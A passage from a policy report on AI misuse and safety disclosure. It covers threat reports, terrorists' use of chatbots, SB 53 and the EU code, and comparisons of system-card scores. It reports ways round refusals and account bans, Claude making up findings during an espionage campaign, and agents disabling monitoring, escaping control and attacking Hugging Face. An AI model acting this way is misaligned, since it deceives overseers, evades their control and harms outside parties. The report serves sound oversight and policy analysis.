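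GAO also judged the finished plan, whereas a developer usually grades one response at a time and asks whether it breaks a rule. Suppose a user asks 20 questions about an event, its venue and the local roads, and each answer would be harmless if given to a tourist. A grader could correctly pass all 20 answers even though together they helped to plan an attack. This may explain the difference between OpenAI's three criticised responses and GAO's usable plan. OpenAI's tests with hidden intent come closer to GAO's standard, but they don't assess what the user could do with all the replies combined.

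## What does recorded misuse show about the disclosed risks?

Developers also publish threat reports, which describe how people misused models after release and how the company caught them. Unlike system cards, which report test results, threat reports cover only misuse that the developer detected and chose to publish. They can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is.

Anthropic's 154-page *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, has seven case studies: two scams, one apparent attempt to recruit American officials, and four influence operations.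 None concerns terrorism or hacking, though people may have used ChatGPT for either.

Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. The count may be this low because those models have stronger safeguards, because fewer people had access to them, or because Anthropic missed some misuse. All the other cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so a model can be useful to a criminal or a spy without being its developer's best.

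### Cyber attacks

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose whom to attack and approved the main steps. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The report also says that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made them up, so people still had to check its work.

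Outside experts disputed how much the model had done. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the lack of technical indicators that other defenders could have used to look for the same attackers. Anthropic's September 2026 report does list them for many of its cases.

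Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how much cheaper the campaign became, because the few steps people still did may have been the slow and expensive ones.

By September 2026, Anthropic wrote that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and breached at least 14 of them. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

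The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. An estimate based on token prices would therefore overstate what he paid. Stolen keys also make account monitoring harder, because the attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

Another group, which Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware if they had. Evading detection was a weak point for Astra in Irregular's tests, but an attacker who can automate repeated attempts may not need a model that does it reliably.

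None of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. Anthropic argues that cheap labour has made "previously marginal targets viable". OpenAI named this risk in the GPT-4 card in 2023, but found GPT-4 no better than existing tools at scouting targets or moving through networks. Attackers now use Claude for both tasks.

Anthropic's claim about costs is plausible, but the report gives no prices and no figures for the same groups working without AI. It defines uplift as the difference in harm with and without AI, so without those figures its statements about uplift are expert judgements rather than measurements.

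Refusals did not prevent these attacks. Anthropic ended the operations through monitoring, in several cases after the attackers had stolen data. The company says it used what it learned to improve detection. But the summary of its card for Opus 5.5, published later in September, still gave no cyber risk level, so readers can't tell whether the recorded attacks changed how much risk Anthropic considers acceptable.

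### Propaganda

Anthropic describes nine influence operations and rates eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. One was in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

Two of these operations support the argument that distribution is the bottleneck. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts promoted them, but most of the content Anthropic identified got little visible response, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic ran the Category Four operation, using Claude to write pro-Russian material for a radio station that already broadcast every day.

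OpenAI also found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI. Two of the operations it described had little effect on social media but placed articles on real news sites in Argentina and several African countries.

These low ratings may understate what propagandists can achieve with a model. Anthropic often catches an operation while its operators are still building it, and can't directly see what happens to content after it leaves Claude. A successful campaign that nobody detected would not be in either report.

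One operation also got round the shortage of willing listeners, the main reason to doubt that the controlled persuasion studies apply to real campaigns. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his posts, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic does not report whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

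The GPT-4 card had warned about propaganda three years earlier. Both companies' models refused some requests. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants to provoke action against them, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In Malaysia, the operator of an election-manipulation platform negotiated milder wording after refusals. The refusals probably prevented some of the worst content, but the operations continued until Anthropic removed the accounts.

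A complete refusal may not stop a campaign either. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused, which a refusal test would count as a success. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The operators apparently had enough staff and other AI models to run it without OpenAI's model.

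Anthropic has changed its cards since its first threat report, which described a commercial influence network. With Mythos Preview in 2026, it added the simulated campaign, which the model must run alone. In most of the recorded operations, though, people were in charge and used Claude for editing, programming or office management. The Central African user had it draft employment contracts and help score the staff.

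### Weapons research

Anthropic's five biological cases involved scientists, some possibly state-supported, and no known terrorists. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that one request concerned a grant application to study mutations that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The work was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked the request, as readers of its system cards would expect.

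The controls on who could use Claude were less successful. The request came through a reseller that served dozens of researchers in a country where Anthropic does not offer its models. The reseller passed refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Within weeks, Claude was helping to edit write-ups of the continuing chikungunya work.

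Anthropic doesn't know whether the researchers meant any harm, since the same work could contribute to a vaccine. The case is therefore weak evidence about bioterrorism, but it is better evidence about the limits of safeguards, because a project can continue with help from elsewhere even when a classifier works exactly as described in the card.

The clearest weapons case in the report falls outside Anthropic's capability thresholds, which don't cover conventional weapons. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* reports that a group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software for a rocket and long-range missiles. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success.

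### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Police and court records of actual attacks describe much more modest help. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had told a chatbot "girlfriend" called Sarai about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth, and prosecutors said the chatbot had encouraged him. A British court later convicted him of treason. The chatbot seems to have given him moral support, which a test of technical knowledge would miss. The case predates both ChatGPT and the GPT-4 card.

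In January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, shooting himself before it exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said the model gave him publicly available information and warnings. The GPT-4 system card had already listed material useful for planning attacks as a risk. If OpenAI's account is right, the model probably saved him some searching, and the safeguard didn't classify his questions as dangerous enough to refuse.

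According to a federal complaint, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025 used an AI chat program to look up information on explosives, and another man shipped him large amounts of material for the bomb. The explosion killed the bomber and injured four other people. The authorities did not name the program, so nobody outside the investigation can compare what it did with a system card.

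These records show that attackers consult chatbots, but they don't establish uplift. If a quarter of a country's adults use chatbots, we would expect about ten of its 40 attackers to use them even if the models gave them no help. To show uplift, investigators would need evidence that an attacker had been stuck and that the model's answer got him past the problem.

Interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, come closer to that kind of evidence. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group and a rival faction. *The Handler Was the App*, by the blogger dexteringram, retells one story from her study. Fighters kept dying at the trenches around military bases, so a commander asked a chatbot how motorcycles could jump the trenches. The fighters practised the jump and then took a base.

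Juelich writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that members also used leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and improve their security. She thinks none of this has yet reached the mass-casualty threshold that AI safety experts worry about.

Her interviews are the strongest public evidence that chatbots have helped a terrorist group fight. But they rely on the memories of former fighters, who may exaggerate or credit the chatbot with something they would have worked out anyway. The chat logs would resolve some of these doubts, if the companies still have them.

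If the accounts are broadly right, they fit the prediction in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers should treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. That probably goes too far, given how many people a pandemic could kill, but the interviews are a good reason to measure uplift for conventional attacks. According to Juelich, Anthropic's researchers have begun testing models on conventional weapons and found that some can do tasks that once required scarce experts.

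### Why banned accounts don't give a rate

Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. There were 1,040 such accounts in total if it caught 80 per cent of them, but 10,400 if it caught 8 per cent. Anthropic does not know which total is closer to the truth.

A rise in bans doesn't show that misuse is rising, because better monitoring can also increase bans. For example, if 1,000 accounts misuse a model one year and the developer catches 20 per cent of them, it bans 200. If misuse falls to 750 accounts the next year but better monitoring catches 40 per cent of them, bans rise to 300.

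The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people involved. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, while the reseller in the chikungunya case served dozens of researchers. Some users switch to another company's AI after a ban. Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation through a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender.

Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose automated systems flag 400 malicious accounts and human investigators separately find 200, with 100 on both lists. The automated systems caught half of the investigators' accounts, so if the methods are independent, they probably caught half of all malicious accounts, and the total is about 800. The two lists contain 500 different accounts, which leaves about 300 undetected. The true total would probably be higher, because careless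 users are likely to be on both lists and careful ones on neither. Undercover testers could provide another estimate, as GAO's investigators inadvertently did when the companies' monitoring failed to stop them.

Neither method works for open-weight models, because their developers can't see who is using them. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that no one can recall such a model after its release, either. OpenAI only learned that the Chinese operators used locally run models because one of them described the work to ChatGPT. As open-weight models improve, careful attackers have more reason to use them, so developers' records could show less misuse even as total misuse grows.

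### What would change the picture

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur, covering cyber, biological and chemical attacks. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attacks in Las Vegas and Palm Springs were far below these thresholds.

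Casper expects the first such event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. If it involved a closed model with the full range of safeguards, that would count against his view and be strong evidence against the claim that such safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it involved an open-weight model, the closed developers' verdicts could all still be correct.

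Predictions about how an attack will happen can't be tested until one does. Testing them also requires a rule for deciding when an attack is AI-enabled. If Boko Haram killed more than 50 people in a raid it had planned partly with a chatbot, investigators would have to decide whether the chatbot made a difference. The paper avoids that problem by focusing on cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which leaves out the kind of terrorism with the most evidence of AI use.

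Casper says that open-weight models reliably trail closed ones by about six months, and that an open-weight model might match the cyber skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If that happens, attackers will be able to get those skills without an account that anyone can ban.

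## What must developers disclose by law, and what can regulators do with it?

Developers at first published system cards voluntarily. The European Union and California now require developers of the most advanced models to assess certain risks and report the results. The EU's regulator sees much more than the public does, while California's officials mostly have to rely on what developers publish. The laws also define the risks differently, and a developer can comply with California's without disclosing anything about conventional bombings or propaganda.

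### What the EU's regulator sees

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026 but is still subject to the Act.

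CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the code developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include violent or radicalising content and risks to democratic processes.

By the time it releases a model, a developer that has signed the code must normally give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report includes:

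- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, its safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- its risk estimates, with a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers draw out the model's full capabilities
- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
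- a description of the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

Developers can redact the report only where national security law requires it. They must usually update the report every six months for their most capable models.

A Model Report should include some information that system cards leave out. For example, OpenAI did not publish what result would have led it to delay Astra again, but a Model Report has to describe what would undermine the case for release.

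The AI Office can see what a test looks like from five samples, but that is too few to confirm the score. If a model fails 1 per cent of the time, five random samples have about a 5 per cent chance of including a failure. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance, and the code lets it ask for more than five.

The public sees at most a summary, which developers publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers can remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as an earlier reference model, or safer.

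### What California makes public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

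A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework.

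Catastrophic risk has a narrow definition in the law. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
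- carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

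### Testing the three risks against the definitions

| Use of a model | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Risk that the EU code always requires developers to assess? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon | Yes, if the possible harm is large enough | Yes |
| Advice on a conventional bombing | No | No, but developers must consider public security more generally |
| Propaganda | No | Yes, if it is strategic and targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
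| Cyber attack directed by a person | No | Yes, if it is large-scale and sophisticated |
| Cyber attack without meaningful human oversight | Yes, if the possible harm is large enough | Yes, if it is large-scale and sophisticated |

SB 53's definition doesn't cover advice on a conventional bombing, however many people the bomb could kill. An ordinary explosive isn't a listed weapon, and a bomber who follows a chatbot's advice commits the murder himself, so the part about unsupervised conduct doesn't apply. For the same reason, the definition doesn't cover the plans GAO obtained for bombings and attacks on the electrical grid, if people would have carried them out. The law would cover a bomb designed to spread radioactive material.

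The EU code has more scope to cover conventional attacks. It lists capabilities for acquiring weapons as a possible source of risk, and risks to public security as a type of risk. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. A developer could argue that advice on a simple bomb fails this test because much older models can give it. That argument would be weaker for sustained, tailored help with a coordinated attack.

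The two laws differ more after an attack. Under the EU code, a developer must report an incident within ten days of learning that its model was involved, if the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model directly or indirectly led to a person's death. A conventional bombing could qualify, but the developer would have to judge whether the chatbot's answers contributed to the attack or the bomber merely consulted it. California's 15-day reporting rule would not normally apply to such a bombing, because most of the incidents it covers involve a catastrophic risk, stolen model parameters or loss of control.

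SB 53 does not cover propaganda because its list of covered conduct does not include persuasion, and changing a population's opinions is neither an injury nor property damage. The law could cover a model that swindled people without human supervision, but only if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses.

The EU code covers large propaganda campaigns more clearly. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes enabling someone to strategically distort what whole populations or important decision-makers believe or do. Because enabling is enough, the definition can cover an operator who has a model write posts aimed at people who will never use the model, which Google's own threshold, read literally, does not cover.

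SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fits cheaper cyber attacks badly. It covers a cyber attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A court could well consider that meaningful oversight, and the definition would then exclude such an attack even if it caused $5 billion in damage. The definition also counts only damage from a single incident, so it leaves out damage spread over many small break-ins, however large the total.

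The EU code refers to lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and to scaling attacks, which is close to a definition of cheaper attacks. It makes no exception for attacks that people supervise. A developer could still argue that the code doesn't cover cheap break-ins at small firms because they aren't "large-scale sophisticated" attacks.

SB 53 has an exception that will probably cause disputes over chemical and biological weapons. Risk from a model's information doesn't count if the information is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Excluding foundation models as sources is sensible, because otherwise a developer could discount a risk by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same information. But suppose a model combines facts from 40 scientific papers to correct a novice's mistake. Although each fact is public,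 the correction may not exist anywhere else, and it is unclear from the text of the law whether the papers contain it in a "substantially similar form".

An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exception among several changes that legislators made while narrowing the bill. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

### Verifying a card or proving it false

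A regulator could try to verify a card's claims, compare them with a standard, or punish a false statement.

Verification requires access to the model or the developer's records. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand both. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or recall a model. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

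The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its capacity is limited, and Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself, and has discussed them with Anthropic and OpenAI.

California's SB 53 doesn't give any agency the power to test a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does protect employees who report violations. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the public cannot see these summaries.

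Neither law sets a maximum acceptable risk that a regulator could compare a card against. Developers write their own thresholds in California and their own acceptance criteria under the EU code. The code is more specific about testing. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and expects evaluators to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A regulator can easily check whether a developer met those conditions.

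In California, a regulator can compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, which gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises to stop 99 per cent of jailbreaks breaks its promise if it stops only 98 per cent, but a company that promises "robust safeguards" may never clearly break it. SB 53 also lets developers change their promises if they publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so a company could drop a commitment to pause development without breaking this law.

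California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. This rule will work better for factual claims than for judgments. If a developer claims that its classifiers check every conversation, a regulator can use the developer's logs to disprove it. The claim that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is hard to disprove without knowing how much is sufficient.

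The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer had published such a claim about its classifiers during a gap like the one Anthropic disclosed in August, it could reply that it honestly believed the classifiers were on. A court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable not to notice for eleven months.

This rule generally doesn't cover statements about conventional attacks or propaganda, because those statements don't concern catastrophic risk. States may be able to use consumer-protection law instead, which isn't limited to the dangers listed in SB 53. Florida's attorney general, for example, is suing OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that at least eight states had already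 sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, including claims that it coached people to hurt or kill others.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

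The European Commission sent questions about safety to about ten companies and questions about copyright and training data to about twenty, according to Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them. The safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test models.

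The requests followed incidents in which models attacked outside systems on their own, so they are not mainly about misuse by people. The answers could still help assess misuse, because developers rely on monitoring to catch attackers whom refusals don't stop. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine companies for misleading answers and can itself evaluate a model if the information is insufficient.

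In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework at least three times in 2026. The first complaint was that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High risk for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

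OpenAI's reply may be correct, but it exposes a weakness in the law. If a company explains one of its own ambiguous rules in the same document where it reports its compliance, it can choose the reading its model satisfies. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking companies to clarify their rules before testing a model.

The later complaints concern GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), which relays a report by Fortune, the Midas Project says OpenAI's governance framework requires a risk level from one to three for cyber attacks, unconventional weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but the cards for these models omit the levels. OpenAI disputes this, saying it complies with the law. It assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it considers the basis of its approach, and says the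 governance framework explains how its practices meet legal requirements.

The complaint is probably weakest for manipulation, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and catastrophic risk doesn't include propaganda. A court might therefore decide that breaking a promise about propaganda doesn't violate SB 53, even if the promise appears in the same document as the framework. For the other categories, OpenAI would have to show that a "Critical" rating under one framework satisfies a duty to assign a level under another.

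California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but none under SB 53. The lawsuit follows an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

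The case concerns models acting against instructions, but it may help establish whether a state can punish misleading safety claims under ordinary business law. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 400 violations would cost one defendant as much as a single maximum penalty under SB 53. It also seeks OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

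The July attack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) in August that a stronger law might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Legislators can judge a proposed rule without deciding why OpenAI supports it.

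### Can disclosure punish honesty?

Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's reports that its agents could disable monitoring, and the company's admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results may give prosecutors more evidence than one that doesn't investigate.

Virkkunen made a similar problem worse when she told reporters, according to cash.ch, that a company which says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is reasonable if the company is describing the product that customers will use. But developers often describe a model as dangerous without its safeguards, and treating that as an admission about the finished product would give them a reason to test less or write more vaguely.

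Disclosure would achieve little unless companies faced consequences for what they disclose. It is better to make the tests and reports compulsory, so that staying silent is also risky. The EU code does this more fully than SB 53 because its signatories must report all relevant results to the AI Office, not just a summary.

### Outside audits

Evaluators test how a model behaves, while auditors can also check whether a company did what it claimed. For instance, SecureBio could test Astra's biological safeguards, but such a test could not have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were off for its contractors. An auditor with access to Anthropic's logs might have noticed within days. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue more generally for such access.

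SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and how far they were involved, but it doesn't require an audit, so a developer can report that it used none. The EU code requires independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as a reference model or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported.

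Outside auditors who depend on one developer for most of their income may hesitate to criticise it, and anyone given access to an unprotected model could leak it. To limit both risks, the EU code requires evaluators to be financially independent of the developer and to have proper security. The risks are a reason to choose auditors carefully, but only a weak argument against having them, since a developer's own staff also depend on it for their income.

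### The case for secrecy

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A full account of a biological test could show an attacker which steps a model can help with, and a description of a successful jailbreak could spread the method before the developer fixes it. Attackers might even use a table of failure rates to pick the weakest model. California's legislators accepted this argument when they exempted incident reports from the state's public records law.

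The argument for secrecy is much stronger for test questions, answers and methods of attack than for summary results. A developer can publish how many requests it tested, which safeguards were on and how often they failed without revealing any of the requests. GAO similarly withheld its prompts but published its findings. Attackers may learn a little from a published failure rate, but they can also find it out by trying the model, while customers and regulators have fewer ways to do so.

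Commercial secrecy needs its own justification, because publishing a result can embarrass a company without helping an attacker. SB 53 lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Legislators could go further and require developers to publish a redacted jailbreak result after fixing the weakness or withdrawing the model.

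## Can customers and the public compare models by their system cards?

The scores in system cards don't directly show which of two chatbots is less likely to help someone commit a violent crime. OpenAI reported a score of 0.959 for GPT-5.6 Sol in difficult conversations about violence, and xAI reported 0.00 for Grok 4.20 on a broad set of harmful requests. OpenAI's score is the share of answers that were safe, while xAI's is the share that were harmful. Sol's failure rate was therefore 4.1 per cent and Grok's was below 0.5 per cent. Grok appears much safer on these figures, but the two models faced different tests.

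Customers and the public can't tell from the published scores which model is safer. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, while xAI sent single requests, and the companies also used different graders and safeguards.

### Comparing models from one developer

Two OpenAI models are easier to compare, but only when both scores come from the same card. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, so anyone comparing GPT-6 Astra with an older model should use the older model's score in the Astra card. That score may come from a later version of the older model than the one OpenAI launched.

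Test conditions also vary within the card. OpenAI ran its main safety tests on Astra without system-level safeguards, but ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for teenagers switched on. So a higher score in the tests for under-18s would not show that Astra treats teenagers more safely than adults.

Some scores disappear from later cards or change after publication. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models had nearly full marks, so readers can't use those tests to compare new models with earlier ones. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores and added results from updated alignment tests. Any comparison that used the health scores from launch would have had the wrong figures.

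### Meta's tests of rival models

Running the same tests on several models removes some of these problems. Meta did this in June 2026 for Muse Spark Contemplating and three rivals. The figures for misuse are percentages:

| Test | What the figure counts | Muse Spark Contemplating | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Refusals of requests about dangerous biology (higher is safer) | 95.4 | 74.7 | 95.4 | 61.5 |
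| Chemical agents | Refusals of requests about chemical weapons (higher is safer) | 99.8 | 88.4 | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Severe cyber misuse | Refusals of the most serious hacking requests (higher is safer) | 98.7 | 99.0 | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| Social engineering | Refusals to help trick someone in a conversation (higher is safer) | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 86.9 |
| Cyber misuse | Hacking requests that succeeded with at least one of 22 jailbreaks (lower is safer) | 7.2 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |

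The entry of 98.7 per cent for refusals of the most serious hacking requests may be a mistake. Meta writes in the text that its new model complied with 0.4 per cent of these requests, which suggests a refusal rate of about 99.6 per cent. The lower figure matches the model's result for all hacking requests.

A separate scorecard covers capabilities, such as knowledge of virology. A higher score means the model is more capable and so probably has a higher inherent risk. Claude has no scores for biology and chemistry because it refused too many of the questions, so the scorecard doesn't measure its knowledge of those subjects.

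The cyber misuse row is the easiest to misread. GPT-5.4's 59.0 per cent is the share of the 600 requests that got through with at least one of the 22 jailbreaks, not the success rate of a typical jailbreak. A single family of jailbreaks accounted for most of the requests that got through. Without any jailbreak, GPT-5.4 helped with 0.8 per cent of the same requests and Claude Opus 4.6 with 21.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 therefore looks safer than Claude against people who simply ask, but less safe against people who try many jailbreaks.

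Results also depend on the judge, the model that grades the answers. Meta published two sets of results for the 600 requests without jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 helped with 5.8 per cent of them (about 35) in one set and 0.8 per cent (about 5) in the other. Meta attributes the difference mainly to using different judges and says the ranking of the models was "largely consistent". Claude came last both times, but Meta's model did better than GPT-5.4 and Gemini in one set (1.3 per cent against 5.8 and 3.5) and worse than both in the other (1.7 against 0.8 and 1.0). The margins of error in the second set overlap, so these tests can't show which of the three is best at refusing plain requests.

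Meta tested Muse Spark Contemplating inside its chat service, Meta AI, with all the safeguards on. It tested rival models through business accounts, which may have looser rules than the public chatbots, and it acknowledges that this is "not an apples-to-apples comparison". Such safeguards can make a large difference. The basic Muse Spark model complied with 68.8 per cent of social engineering requests on its own, but with less than 0.5 per cent inside Meta AI.

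Those safeguards don't explain all of Meta's lead on the jailbreak test, though. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April, gives a score of 9.0 per cent for the basic model without them. That is still far better than any rival's score, so the lead probably reflects how Meta trained the model.

### How the choice of tests changes a ranking

The April scorecard was longer and less favourable to Meta. Muse Spark did worst of the four models on AgentHarm, which tests models that can use tools on malicious tasks. It completed 26.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 8.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also did worst on two tests of prompt injection. Meta left these tests out in June because the new model had no such tools in Meta AI. That was reasonable for that product, but a reader who saw only the June table would have got a much better impression of Meta's models.

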